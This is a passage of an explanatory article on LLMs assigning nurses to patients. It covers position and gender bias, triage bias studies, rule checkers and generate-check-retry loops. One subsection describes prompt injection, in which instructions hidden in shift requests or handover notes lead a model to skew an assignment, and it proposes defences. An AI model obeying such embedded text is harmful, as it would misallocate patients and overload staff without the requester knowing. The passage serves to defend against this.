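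The 288 outputs are closer to 96 independent results, because each combination of model and prompt was run three times and gave the same choice every time. The models had their reasoning turned off and could write at most 100 tokens. Reasoning greatly improved GPT-5.4's rosters, so it might change these choices too. The test covered three models on one day, 14 August 2026, and used synthetic cases with no option to call the nurses equal.

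### Why Candidate A won

The swapping design separates the effect of the nurse's gender from the effect of being Candidate A, but it can't show why the models favoured Candidate A. Candidate A had the label "A" and came first in the prompt, and the instructions told the model to evaluate that candidate first. The prompt's example of a correctly formatted answer also had "A" as the choice, which the models may have copied.

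These explanations call for different fixes. If the example causes the problem, changing one letter would solve it, but that change wouldn't remove an effect of order. Identifying the cause would require varying the features separately, for instance by listing Candidate B first or putting "B" in the example. Four features with two settings each give 16 combinations to test.

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that when models pick from a list, their choices shift further towards the beginning as the list gets longer. Reversing the numbering of the options showed that this was mainly due to their order rather than a preference for particular numbers. Order could therefore affect a model's choice more when a prompt lists 30 nurses than when it lists two.

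### Broken ties and distorted preferences

Choosing the first of two equal nurses is arbitrary, but it doesn't give the patient a worse nurse. List order would be a more serious problem if it could make a model pick the candidate it would otherwise consider weaker. *Fragile preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2026) tested for this with CVs for four professions, including registered nurses.

Their method uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so even a slight bias toward the option listed first can decide every comparison. At a higher temperature, the answers vary, and a preference that this bias had hidden can show up in the totals.

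Suppose a model scores nurse X at 5.0 and nurse Y at 5.1, then adds 0.2 to the score of whoever is listed first. At temperature zero, the nurse listed first always wins, so X and Y look equal when both orders are tested. Now suppose a higher temperature adds uniform random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction to the first nurse's score. Y then wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall. At temperature zero, the bonus for being listed first hid the model's preference for Y.

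Yin and colleagues found such hidden preferences. In one case, a model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one CV as the other after they balanced the order of the CVs. Order had a much stronger effect than gender. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman at temperature zero, it chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time. The favoured position was usually the first for strong CVs and the second for weaker ones, so moving a nurse up the list wouldn't always make the model more likely to choose them.

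These figures probably overstate how often order would decide between ordinary candidates. Yin and colleagues deliberately compared options of similar quality, and selected them partly because the models' choices changed with the order. The three models that compared CVs are also small and now old.

### When gender matching is legitimate

Li and colleagues ran six intimate tasks with both female and male patients, and the patient's gender had a large effect on which nurse the models chose. They compared 108 pairs of outputs in which only the patient's gender differed. Changing the patient from female to male switched the choice from the female nurse to the male nurse in 57 pairs, and never the other way. The models chose the female nurse both times in 48 pairs and the male nurse both times in three. For the two tasks after childbirth, the models always chose the female nurse.

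Being Candidate A still mattered, but mostly when the patient was a man:

| Patient | Male nurse chosen when he was Candidate A | Male nurse chosen when he was Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 3 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Male | 49 of 54 | 11 of 54 |

Matching nurses to patients by gender is sometimes good care. A patient may want a nurse of the same gender for a catheter change because of modesty, religion or a past assault, and a hospital has good reason to meet that request if it can. Li and colleagues accept that privacy, dignity and culture can make gender relevant, and say that their audit can't show whether any particular match was appropriate.

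But no patient in the audit had expressed a preference. The models could infer one only from the patient's gender, and many patients don't mind who treats them or would rather have the nurse they know. Li and colleagues recommend recording what patients ask for instead of inferring it from their gender. A recorded request can be a soft rule, or a hard one if the hospital has promised to honour it.

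Inferred matching also disadvantages staff. If the system never sends a male nurse to female patients, he loses work and practice for reasons unrelated to his competence, and his female colleagues have to do more of the intimate care. This starts to look like discrimination, especially for tasks such as drawing blood, where privacy is a weak justification. Li and colleagues didn't vary the patient's gender in those tasks, so it is unknown whether the models would match by gender there too.

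The table also shows that the models' behaviour is hard to defend as respect for privacy, and a hospital would have trouble justifying it as a written policy. Women got a nurse of their own gender in 105 of 108 outputs, but men did in only 60 of 108, and whether a man got a male nurse depended mostly on who was Candidate A.

Studies of hiring suggest that demographic effects depend on both the model and the decision. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), LLMs were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, yet they recommended paying her less. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compared groups of Indian names and found no significant differences in three models but 29 in a fourth. A hospital would therefore have to test the model it plans to use on the decision that model would make.

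### Irrelevant details in triage

Similar problems affect how LLMs rank patients. This matters for staffing because a model might also score the acuity on which an assignment depends.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, took 9,346 cases from the emergency records of a Boston hospital and gave each patient an invented first name. They then made a second version of each case with the same medical facts but the opposite gender and a matching name. They had five models rate the urgency of both versions on the usual five-level scale. They also tried telling the models to ignore demographics, and removing the patient's name, age and gender.

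| Model | Pairs rated differently | Women rated less urgent for each man rated less urgent | Pairs rated differently when told to ignore demographics | Pairs rated differently with name, age and gender removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 34.3% | 13.5% |
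| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 48.9% | 63.5% |

The first column of percentages mixes bias with inconsistency. Removing the name, age and gender should leave the two versions of a case almost identical, yet Nemotron still rated 63.5% of the pairs differently. Much of its original 43.8% is therefore probably noise. Gemini's percentage probably contains much less noise, because it changed its rating in only about 0.4% of cases when Young and Matthews gave it the same text twice.

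The ratio of changes that hurt women to changes that hurt men is better evidence of bias, since random changes should hurt both about equally. DeepSeek changed its ratings less often than Nemotron, but when it did, it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. So a model with fairly steady ratings can still be more biased than an erratic one.

Telling the models to ignore demographics helped little and made two of them much less consistent. When asked to reason step by step, four of the five rated a larger share of pairs differently, and all five agreed less with the hospital's ratings. These models were not trained to reason and could write only about a thousand tokens, so reasoning models might do better.

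A patient's way of speaking can also affect a model's decisions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with practising doctors on whether a patient could stay at home, needed a visit or needed a test. On the original cases, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the doctors (91.7% against 90.5%). When the description became more emotional or colloquial, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points.

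Such rewriting might change the medical meaning as well as the tone. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where most doctors gave the same answer before and after the rewriting. On these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2, averaged over changes of gender and tone. The doctors' accuracy barely changed, but the comparison favors them because the researchers had kept only cases where most doctors' answers stayed the same.

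Some tests find no clear demographic effect. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, varied patients' race and sex in questions to OpenAI's consumer health tool, and neither made a significant difference. But the study was too small to rule out an effect. Its results are compatible with the tool underrating the urgency of Black patients' conditions anywhere from 8 percentage points less often to 14 points more often than it does for white patients.

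### Instructions hidden in free text

An LLM receives its instructions and the material to work on as a single stream of text. It cannot reliably distinguish the charge nurse's rules, which are orders, from a shift request, which is only information. Text that exploits this is called *prompt injection*, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as input that the model interprets "as instructions rather than data".

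Ward staffing involves a lot of free text, such as shift requests, handover notes and messages from patients or relatives. If any of it contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it. The result could resemble the assignment at the start of this section, which left one nurse nearly idle without breaking a rule. The person who asked for the assignment may never have read the text containing the instruction. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* describes this weakness as well documented and warns that harmful text can also arrive through connected software without the user's knowledge.

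Text can sway a model without containing an instruction. Ramaswamy and colleagues added remarks from family or friends who played down the patient's symptoms. In cases where doctors considered either of two neighbouring levels of urgency reasonable, the share of changed recommendations rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all the changed answers were still medically acceptable, and only about half of the changes were towards less urgent care. But a staffing model has to choose between acceptable options, and a nurse who describes her last shift as exhausting could influence its choice without meaning to manipulate it.

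### Remedies

Swap tests can reveal arbitrary and biased choices before a ward relies on a model. The tester exchanges two names, genders or places in the list, leaves everything else unchanged and counts how often the choice changes. Sending the same text several times shows how often the choice changes without a swap. On the invented ward, P6 and P10 suit this test because the rules treat them alike. Over many runs with their places exchanged, each should get a registered nurse about equally often.

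Shuffling the list once before each real request only randomises who benefits from the order, as Yin and colleagues point out. This stops the same nurse from benefiting every day, but the model may still pick a worse candidate. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a better procedure for comparing two answers, which would also work for two nurses. It queries the model in both orders, accepts a preference only if both replies agree, and otherwise chooses at random. This doubles the number of requests and still misses weak preferences like the one for nurse Y.

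If the model can answer "equivalent", it doesn't have to pick one option when neither is better. Li and colleagues recommend this but didn't test it, and the evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Yin and colleagues tried a tie option and still found order effects. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that the model switched between answering and abstaining on 7.8% of items when only the position of the answer options changed. So an "equivalent" answer also needs to be checked with the options in both orders.

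Equal scores can also hide real differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs of answers in which one answer was better but a model had given both the same score. When asked to compare the two directly, the model nearly always picked one, and it was right 78.5% of the time. In about half of the technical tasks that Li and colleagues tested, both nurses got the maximum score of 100, so neither could score higher than the other. The nurses in those tasks were equal, but on a ward, two scores of 100 might hide a difference that matters to the patient.

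Once a tie seems real, something other than the model should break it. Li and colleagues suggest open criteria such as workload, availability, travel distance and continuity of care (keeping a patient with the same nurse). If these don't settle it, an ordinary program can choose at random or rotate through the nurses. Random draws are fair in the long run but produce streaks. With two equally suitable nurses, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the same one gets the isolation patient five shifts running. A rotation avoids this, but someone has to record whose turn it is. Asking the LLM to "pick one at random" doesn't solve the problem, because the order of the list could affect that choice too.

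Removing details that the decision doesn't need is easy and sometimes effective. For most assignments, the model can work with codes in place of names, and a field marked "asked for a female nurse" can replace the patient's gender. This worked very well for Gemini in Young and Matthews's test, but *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports that models still ranked job applicants by ethnicity when the CVs had no names, because other details revealed it. Some details also have a legitimate use, as age does in judging how urgent a case is.

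The same approach limits manipulation. If a shift-request form offers only a date, a shift and a choice such as "day off" or "no nights", staff have nowhere to write an instruction. Where free text is unavoidable, a separate step can convert it into those fixed fields, and a person can check them before they reach the model that makes the assignment. Marking the notes as information in the prompt may help, but the model may still follow instructions in them. It is also useful to run the request again without the notes. If Chloe's load rises from one patient to three in that second run, someone should read her note.

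## Programs that check an assignment against the rules

A checker is an ordinary program that tests an assignment against each hard rule, such as a limit of 8 points of acuity per nurse. It gives the same result every time for the same assignment, whether an LLM or a charge nurse made it. It can't determine why a model gave one nurse only a single patient, because the assignment doesn't show the reason.

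*Validated Intent Compilation for Constrained Routing in LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026) describes a checker for LLM output in another field, satellite networking. An LLM turns a request into routing rules. Because these rules can be correctly formatted but mean the wrong thing, they must pass eight fixed tests before they reach the network. The designers preferred fixed tests to a second learned model partly because every rejection comes with a human-readable error message.

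### Why checking is quick

Checking an assignment is much easier than finding one. The invented ward has 1,048,576 ways to give each patient one nurse, but a checker checks only the assignment it receives. It runs 52 small tests: ten to confirm that each patient has one nurse, twelve on the nurses' totals and pairings, and thirty on which nurses may take which patients.

As a roster gets larger, the number of possible rosters grows much faster than the work of checking one. A four-week roster for 50 nurses has 1,400 entries, each of which is one of three kinds of shift or a day off, so the number of possible rosters has 843 digits. A program can check one roster by going through its 1,400 entries only a few times. Doubling the number of nurses roughly doubles the program's work but squares the number of possible rosters.

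The scheduling problems that Jain and Wetter gave their models are NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed answer to such a problem, but no known method always finds an answer quickly. Many individual cases are still easy to solve, including the ward's.

A checker can't confirm a model's answer that no assignment satisfies the rules, because that requires a solver to rule out every possible assignment.

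### Reading the model's output

A checker can only test what it can read, so the prompt should require a fixed format. For the ward, ten lines such as "P1, Ana" would be enough. *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (Ceschia, Dang and colleagues, 2015), which sets the rules of a contest for rostering programs, requires entries such as "Mary, Tue, Night, HeadNurse". Sharma and Sharma, who used rosters from the first competition, also had the models state the number of entries at the top, which makes it easy to tell when a reply stops too early. A small vocabulary also helps. The rosters that Jeon and colleagues used allow only four possible words in a cell, so any other word is an error.

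The program that reads the output, called a parser, may safely ignore a polite opening sentence, but it should reject the whole assignment if any entry is unclear. For example, if a line reads "P4, Ben or Chloe", skipping it would leave P4 without a nurse. A crash should have the same result as a rejection. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026) describes this "fail-closed" approach in a system that answers questions from clinical databases and gives no answer if evidence is missing or the validation step isn't available.

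Next, the checker matches every name to the official staff and patient lists. This catches invented names, such as the container names that Tso and colleagues found. The match has to be exact, because replacing an unknown name with the nearest known one is dangerous when a single character separates P1 from P10. Staff numbers are safer than first names, since two nurses called Ana may be on the same shift.

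The checker must also start from the official patient list and look for each patient in the assignment. An empty assignment passes R2 to R7, because no nurse has too many patients or the wrong patient. The number of breaches per entry can likewise make a half-empty schedule look good, so Sharma and Sharma interpret it only alongside the share of required entries that are present.

In *Automating Rule-Compliant and Equitable Call Schedules for Orthopedic Surgery Residents*, Vivekanantha, Bouchard and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write month-long on-call schedules for simulated groups of trainee surgeons, then used a Python script to test each schedule against 14 rules. They prompted the model to leave a cell blank and explain why if it couldn't fill the cell within the rules. This is a sensible way to report a problem, but the checker still has to count the blank as a night without a surgeon,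 even if the model explains it.

### Facts from hospital records

A checker should take only the pairing of nurses with patients from the model's output. Everything else it needs, such as certificates, acuity scores and infections, should come from hospital records. If the model writes "Ben (chemotherapy certified): P1" when Ben isn't certified, a checker that relies on the part in brackets will pass the assignment, and P1 will get a nurse without the training.

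Vivekanantha and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write each trainee's year of training next to their name in the on-call schedules. Several of the 14 rules depend on that year, such as the rule that junior trainees must take at least as many calls as senior ones. If the model wrote the wrong year and the script used it, a schedule that broke this rule could pass. The script also had access to the correct years, in the file that supplied the model's input, but the article doesn't say which years it used.

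Totals also need checking, because models often misstate them. *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) describes PROVE, a system that checks clinical trial reports by recalculating each displayed percentage from the underlying counts. The clinical database system is stricter, because the LLM that reviews an answer cannot replace a wrong number itself. It can only send back an instruction, and the system then runs a new database query to get the number.

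### The tests

Here is a checker for the invented ward in pseudocode, a mixture of program and plain English:

```
read patients and nurses from hospital records
read pairs (patient, nurse) from the model's output

for each pair:
    if the patient or nurse is not in the records: reject and stop

for each patient in the records:
    R1 fails if the number of nurses paired with the patient is not 1

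for each nurse in the records:
    group = all patients paired with this nurse
    R2 fails if group has more than 3 patients
    R3 fails if the total acuity of group is more than 8
    R7 fails if group has both an immunosuppressed patient
        and a patient in isolation

for each pair:
    R4 fails if the patient has chemotherapy
        and the nurse has no chemotherapy certificate
    R5 fails if the patient's acuity is 4
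        and the nurse is a new graduate
    R6 fails if the patient needs push drugs
        and the nurse is a practical nurse

accept only if no rule failed
```

The ward's rules refer to Ana, Chloe and Dev by name, but the code checks the facts about them that the rules depend on, so it will still work tomorrow with other staff. It will also reject Ana for chemotherapy patients if her certificate runs out, which a test for the name "Ana" would not do.

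Suppose a model produces the compliant assignment from earlier, but with P6 and P9 swapped:

| Nurse | Patients | Number | Total acuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | P1, P2, P9 | 3 | 8 |
| Ben | P3, P7 | 2 | 8 |
| Chloe | P4, P5, P8 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | P6, P10 | 2 | 2 |

Every patient has one nurse, and no nurse has more than three patients or exceeds 8 points. Ana has the chemotherapy patients, Chloe has no patient of acuity 4, and Dev has no patients on push drugs. Only R7 fails, because Ana has both P1 and P9, which a charge nurse who glanced at the totals could easily miss.

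The checker should report which rule failed, the people involved and the values, for example "R7 failed: Ana has P1 (immunosuppressed) and P9 (isolation)". The program that checks entries to the nurse rostering competition reports only a total for each hard rule. Totals are enough to judge a contest, but a count of one forbidden shift sequence doesn't show a manager which nurse or day is involved.

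The report is more useful if it also lists the rules that passed and any that the checker skipped. Vivekanantha and colleagues applied only 12 of their 14 rules in months when no junior trainee needed a senior as backup. They write that the script skipped rules 11 and 14, but their results table lists 12 and 14. Rule 11 shares out backup calls evenly, so it makes sense to skip it when there are none. Rule 12 limits the difference in total calls between neighbouring years of training and applies with or without backups, so the table probably has a misprint. A list printed by the script would have shown which rules it skipped.

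### When the checker is wrong

Formalisation means turning a rule written in ordinary language into code or mathematics. Mistakes at this step are dangerous because the checker still runs and returns clear results.

The simplest mistake is to leave out a rule. Without R7, the ward's checker accepts 820 assignments, of which 718 are compliant and 102 put P1 and P9 with the same nurse, including the swap above. Accepting an assignment that breaks a rule is called a false acceptance.

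A programmer can also get a rule backwards. R4 says that chemotherapy patients go only to Ana. It is easy to misread this as "Ana takes only chemotherapy patients", which would lead to the following test:

```
R4 fails if the nurse has a chemotherapy certificate
    and the patient does not have chemotherapy
```

This version rejects the original, compliant assignment because Ana also has P6. It rejects 558 of the 718 compliant assignments. It accepts the other 160, along with 166 assignments that give P1 or P2 to a nurse without a certificate. One of those 166 gives P1 to Chloe, the new graduate. Staff would soon complain about the wrong rejections, but they might not notice the wrong acceptances until a patient was harmed.

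Small errors in coding a limit also matter. If the programmer writes R3 as "less than 8" instead of "at most 8", the checker rejects the original assignment because Ben has exactly 8 points. P7 can go only to Ben or Dev, and Ben always reaches 8 points if he has both P3 and P7. The faulty checker would therefore accept only assignments that give P7 to Dev, the practical nurse, which a charge nurse might well consider the worse choice.

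*OptArgus* (2026), a system for finding errors in mathematical models written by LLMs, sorts these errors into types, several of which apply to checkers. They include missing rules, rules that the text only implies, wrong limits, and firm rules treated as preferences. Another type is adding things up at the wrong level. A staffing checker would make this error if it tested the ward's average number of patients per nurse when the law limits the number for each nurse.

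Templates can prevent some of these errors. PROVE lets staff express extra requirements through fixed templates and connects each one to a test on the local computer. A ward's template might read "No patient who needs ___ may go to a nurse without ___". A programmer would write and test the code behind it once, and a charge nurse could then fill in the blanks without working out which way round the condition goes.

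### Two nights in any week

A rule can also go wrong because one of its words has two meanings. *A Goal Programming Model for Nurse Shift Scheduling Incorporating Flexible Constraints* (Demircioğlu and Mutlu, 2026) presents a 28-day roster for the operating rooms of a public hospital in Türkiye. The hospital's 37 permanent nurses had complained about working too many nights in one week, so one of the aims was to schedule no more than two nights a week.

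The program counted nights in four fixed blocks: days 1 to 7, 8 to 14, 15 to 21 and 22 to 28. No nurse in the finished roster had more than two nights in any block, so the roster's penalty for breaking the limit was zero. Yet five nurses worked three nights in a row. A nurse who works the nights of days 6, 7 and 8 has two nights in the first block and one in the second, so neither block is over the limit. The coded rule would also allow four nights in a row, on days 6 to 9, although no nurse in this roster worked that many.

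A rolling count fixes this by testing every run of seven days, such as days 1 to 7, 2 to 8 and 3 to 9, instead of four separate blocks. This makes 22 tests for each nurse. The run from day 2 to day 8 contains all three nights, so the roster fails. Demircioğlu and Mutlu point out this remedy and warn that the stricter count might make the roster impossible to fill.

A solver made this roster, not an LLM, and it treated the two-night limit as a goal with a penalty rather than a hard rule. The hospital hadn't put the roster into use. But a checker that counted nights in the same fixed weeks would also have passed it. Counting this way isn't a programming error if "week" means Monday to Sunday. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether it limits nights per calendar week or nights close together, so a manager has to decide.

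### Why last week's roster is an input

The second International Nurse Rostering Competition has four hard rules:

- H1: A nurse works at most one shift a day.
- H2: Every shift has at least the minimum number of nurses for each skill.
- H3: A nurse's shifts on two consecutive days never form a forbidden sequence, such as a late shift followed by an early one.
- H4: A nurse fills only posts for which they have the skill.

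Entrants plan one week at a time. For each week, their program receives a history file, which includes the shift each nurse worked on the last day of the previous week. Of the four hard rules, only H3 requires this file.

Mischek and Musliu (2017), in *Integer programming model extensions for a multi-stage nurse rostering problem*, wrote the rules as mathematics, and H3 took them two formulas. Let x(n, s, d) be 1 if nurse n works shift s on day d, and 0 otherwise. Leaving skills aside, for every nurse and every pair of shifts in which t may not follow s:

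- Within the week: x(n, s, d) + x(n, t, d + 1) ≤ 1, for days 1 to 6.
- At the start of the week: x(n, t, 1) = 0, if s was the nurse's shift on the last day of the previous week.

A checker with only the first formula would pass any test that stayed within one week, so a programmer could easily believe it was finished.

The competition's sample data show how much the second formula can matter. An early shift may not follow a late or night shift, and a late shift may not follow a night shift.

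| Nurse | Skills | Last day of previous week | Shifts forbidden on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrick | Head nurse, nurse | Night | Early, late |
| Andrea | Head nurse, nurse | Early | None |
| Stefaan | Head nurse, nurse | Off | None |
| Sara | Nurse | Late | Early |
| Nguyen | Nurse | Off | None |

In the sample week, Monday needs at least one head nurse and one nurse on the early shift, and the same on the late shift. Thirty-six ways of filling just those four posts obey H1, H2 and H4, but only two of them also obey H3. A checker without the history file would accept all 36. Under H3, Patrick can't take any of the posts, so Andrea and Stefaan must be the head nurses, in either order. Nguyen has to work the early shift and Sara the late one.

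The competition's software, not the entrant's program, writes the history file. A hospital should likewise take last week's shifts from its records of who actually worked. If someone covered for a sick colleague on Sunday night, the published roster is wrong about both of them.

Recent studies have not checked rules across the boundary between one schedule and the next. Vivekanantha and colleagues banned calls on consecutive days, but the input they describe has no field for the previous month's calls. A trainee on call on the last night of one month could be on call again the next night without breaking any rule the script could test, unless someone had entered the second date as unavailable. Demircioğlu and Mutlu's rule against a day shift straight after a night shift covers only pairs of days within the 28-day schedule, so a nurse who worked the night before day 1 could still be given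 a day shift on day 1. Their rolling count would also need data from the previous schedule, since a seven-day period that includes day 1 can begin up to six days earlier.

### Testing the checker

A good way to test a checker is to take a compliant assignment and alter it so that it breaks exactly one rule. The ward's original assignment needs only small changes:

| Change | The only rule it breaks | Reason |
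|---|---|---|
| Remove P10 | R1 | P10 has no nurse |
| Move P10 to Chloe | R2 | Chloe has 4 patients, with 7 points |
| Move P10 to Ben | R3 | Ben has 9 points, with 3 patients |
| Move P2 to Dev | R4 | Dev has no chemotherapy certificate |
| Swap P4 and P7 | R5 | Chloe has a patient of acuity 4 |
| Move P4 to Dev | R6 | Dev has a patient on push drugs |
| Swap P6 and P9 | R7 | Ana has both P1 and P9 |

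Breaking one rule at a time matters because a second breach can hide a missing test. If an altered assignment broke both R3 and R7, a checker with no test for R7 would still reject it for breaking R3.

The tester should also compare the reason for each rejection with the expected one. When P2 moves to Dev, the backwards version of R4 fails as it should, but its report lists Ana and P6 instead of Dev and P2. Someone who looked only at whether R4 had failed would think the test was working. Running the unaltered assignment also reveals the error, so a set of tests needs some assignments that should pass.

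Other tests should cover cases at the limits. A nurse with three patients and 8 points must pass, as Ben does with P3, P4 and P5 in the second assignment in the previous section. A sequence rule needs test cases on the first and last days of the roster, and a certificate rule needs one where the certificate expires during the shift.

It also helps to have two people write separate checkers from the same written rules and run both on the same assignments. If the checkers disagree, either one has a bug or the wording can be read in two ways. The ward is small enough that testers can compare results on all 1,048,576 assignments, and both checkers should accept the same 718. On a real ward, testers would have to use a sample, and comparing only the final verdicts on random assignments would reveal very few faults. If one of this ward's checkers lacked R7, a thousand random assignments would have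 only about a 9% chance of including one on which the verdicts differed. Comparing the results for each rule would expose the fault almost immediately, because P1 and P9 share a nurse in a quarter of random assignments.

Two checkers can still share a mistake. If both programmers take "week" to mean Monday to Sunday, their programs will agree on every roster, even if the ward defines it differently. The programmers therefore need to work separately, and preferably one of them should know the ward. In the on-call study, the person who built the scheduling program also verified the schedules by hand. That can catch a coding error but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding of a rule.

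To find such misunderstandings, a tester can run the checker on several months of past assignments and show charge nurses who know the ward the breaches it reports and a sample of the assignments it passed. A reported breach might be real, or it could come from an out-of-date record, a lawful exception that nobody wrote down, or a badly coded rule. If the nurses object to an assignment that passed, a rule may be missing.

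Past rosters can't serve as an answer key, though, because they may break the rules themselves. The manual roster that Demircioğlu and Mutlu compared with their own had about three day shifts a week that came straight after a night shift, and at least seven assignments a week that cut into a required rest period. A checker would be right to flag all of these, even though the hospital had worked that roster.

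### What a checker cannot judge

Some rules are too vague for a program to test. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) examined 234 hard constraints in briefs for brainstorming ideas and found that only 104 of them (44.4%) contained a number that a fixed program could test. The share is probably higher for staffing rules, since many are limits or can be checked by looking up a certificate. But a program can't test "don't overload new staff" until someone defines it more precisely. R5 is one attempt, but it still lets Chloe have three patients who each need a good deal of care. When people can't agree on a definition, a person should judge whether an assignment follows the rule. For rules written in ordinary language, PROVE allows an LLM only to suggest things to look at, and a fixed test or a human reviewer decides whether anything is wrong.

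A checker also can't detect a missing rule. Demircioğlu and Mutlu ran their program once with only its obligatory rules, which covered staffing levels and basic limits such as one shift a day for each permanent nurse. The resulting roster met all of these rules, but every nurse worked all 28 days, and some worked seven nights in a week. The roster also got a perfect score for equality because everyone worked the same number of days.

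Wrong records can also make the checker give a wrong result without warning. If a nurse has gone home sick but is still on the staff list, the checker will accept an assignment that gives them three patients. It also can't detect an acuity score that is too low, as in the earlier example of P5. The checker can make such errors easier to spot by printing the values it used. If it prints "Chloe: P4 (2), P5 (2), P8 (2)", a charge nurse who spent the morning with P5 may see at once that P5's score is wrong.

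## Generating, checking and trying again

When a checker rejects a model's assignment, the ward still needs one that follows the rules. The easiest option is to ask the model again. A program sends the request to the model, runs the checker on the reply, and either accepts the assignment or asks for another. After a fixed number of failures, it stops and hands the case to a person.

The program needs a limit on retries because some requests are infeasible, as on the invented ward when Ana is off sick, and it would otherwise retry them indefinitely. The checker can't distinguish an infeasible request from a hard one, so after three failures in a row the charge nurse knows only that the model hasn't found an answer.

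### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed a general version of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argued that LLMs can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting candidates, so any guarantee has to come from outside programs called critics. The loop releases a plan only if every critic for a hard rule accepts it, so a released plan is as trustworthy as the critics, however poor the model is. But the critics can't guarantee that the loop will release a plan, because that depends on the model proposing a good one.

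In their early results, an LLM solved 82% of a set of block-stacking puzzles within 15 rounds, with a plan-checking program giving feedback on each attempt. It solved only about 10% when the objects and actions had disguised names, because it rarely proposed a plausible plan.

GPT-5.4 Thinking got 86% of Jeon and colleagues' nurse rosters right without a checker, which counts against the earlier claim that LLMs can't plan. There is still a good case for an outside checker, because the other 14% were wrong.

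Kambhampati and colleagues deliberately kept people out of the repeated prompting because taking part would use too much of their time and risk the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's cues. A charge nurse who already sees a good assignment could steer the model towards it with hints and then believe that the model had found it.

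### What to tell the model after a rejection

The program can send back only "try again", name one broken rule, list all the broken rules, or suggest a repair. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) tested the loop on four kinds of scheduling problem with up to ten tries. By default, the program sent back the model's last answer and a list of everything wrong with it.

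| Task | GPT-4o, one try | GPT-4o, up to ten | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one try | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Routes between cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Finding a free meeting time | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

They then varied the feedback on the last task, using the smaller GPT-4o-mini. A bare rejection consistently did worse than the full list of errors, but naming only the first error worked about as well as naming them all. That task has essentially one kind of rule, which is that the meeting can't clash with anyone's calendar. The full list may help more on a ward with seven kinds of rule.

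Fixing one failure can also cause another. In the assignment from the previous section where Ana has both P1 and P9, the model might respond to "R7 failed" by moving P9 to another nurse. Adding P9 would give Ben 10 points of acuity or Chloe four patients. Only Dev can take P9 without any further change. The checker therefore has to rerun every test on each new attempt, including those the last attempt passed.

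Showing GPT-4o-mini more of its earlier failed answers also improved its results, though going beyond about ten added little. Asking it for several solutions each time raised its success rate at finding meeting times from 61.6% to 87.4%, but the checker then had many more candidates to test.

Gundawar and colleagues also tried deleting options that the critics had ruled out, such as a hotel with a seven-night minimum for a five-night stay. This raised GPT-4o's success on itineraries from 21.1% to 36.1% but barely helped GPT-4o-mini. On the ward, this would mean sending each patient's details with a list of the nurses who may be assigned to that patient, so that Dev is never listed as an option for P4.

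These are old models. How much feedback helps depends on whether the model can use it, and Jeon and colleagues' small left-to-right model mostly couldn't.

### Call schedules for trainee surgeons

The clearest test of the loop on clinical staff is the on-call study by Vivekanantha and colleagues. They based ten 28-day blocks on the usual staffing and leave requests at three hospital sites of one Canadian training programme. Five of the blocks included junior trainees who needed a backup, so the model had to schedule a senior trainee alongside them.

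GPT-5.2, set to a medium level of reasoning, received the 14 rules, which covered leave, rest, weekend limits and fairness. For example, each trainee had to have between two and seven calls. The model also received a procedure for following the rules, which was to fill the weekends first, then the weekdays, working from the most junior trainees to the most senior.

If the checking script found a violation, the model had to start again, apparently without being told what was wrong. A run failed after three non-compliant schedules. If the model took longer than 500 seconds, the script cut it off and restarted it, but these timeouts didn't count towards the three. Each block had three runs, for a total of 30.

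| | Blocks without backup | Blocks with backup |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 15 | 15 |
| Runs that ended with a compliant schedule | 15 (100%) | 13 (86.7%) |
| Schedules completed | 15 | 25 |
| Completed schedules that complied | 15 (100%) | 13 (52%) |
| Timeouts | 1 | 13 |
| Mean time for a successful run | 236 seconds | 448 seconds |
| Mean cost of a successful run | $0.15 | $0.24 |

Vivekanantha and colleagues don't report the 52%, but it can be calculated from their text. Among the 13 successful runs with backup, four needed one retry because of a non-compliant schedule and one needed two, which makes six rejected schedules. The two failed runs produced three each. That makes 12 rejected schedules and 13 accepted ones, so 52% of the 25 were accepted.

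The model's schedules for the harder blocks broke a rule about half the time, but with retries, 13 of the 15 runs produced a compliant schedule. Eight runs complied with their first completed schedule, four with their second and one with their third.

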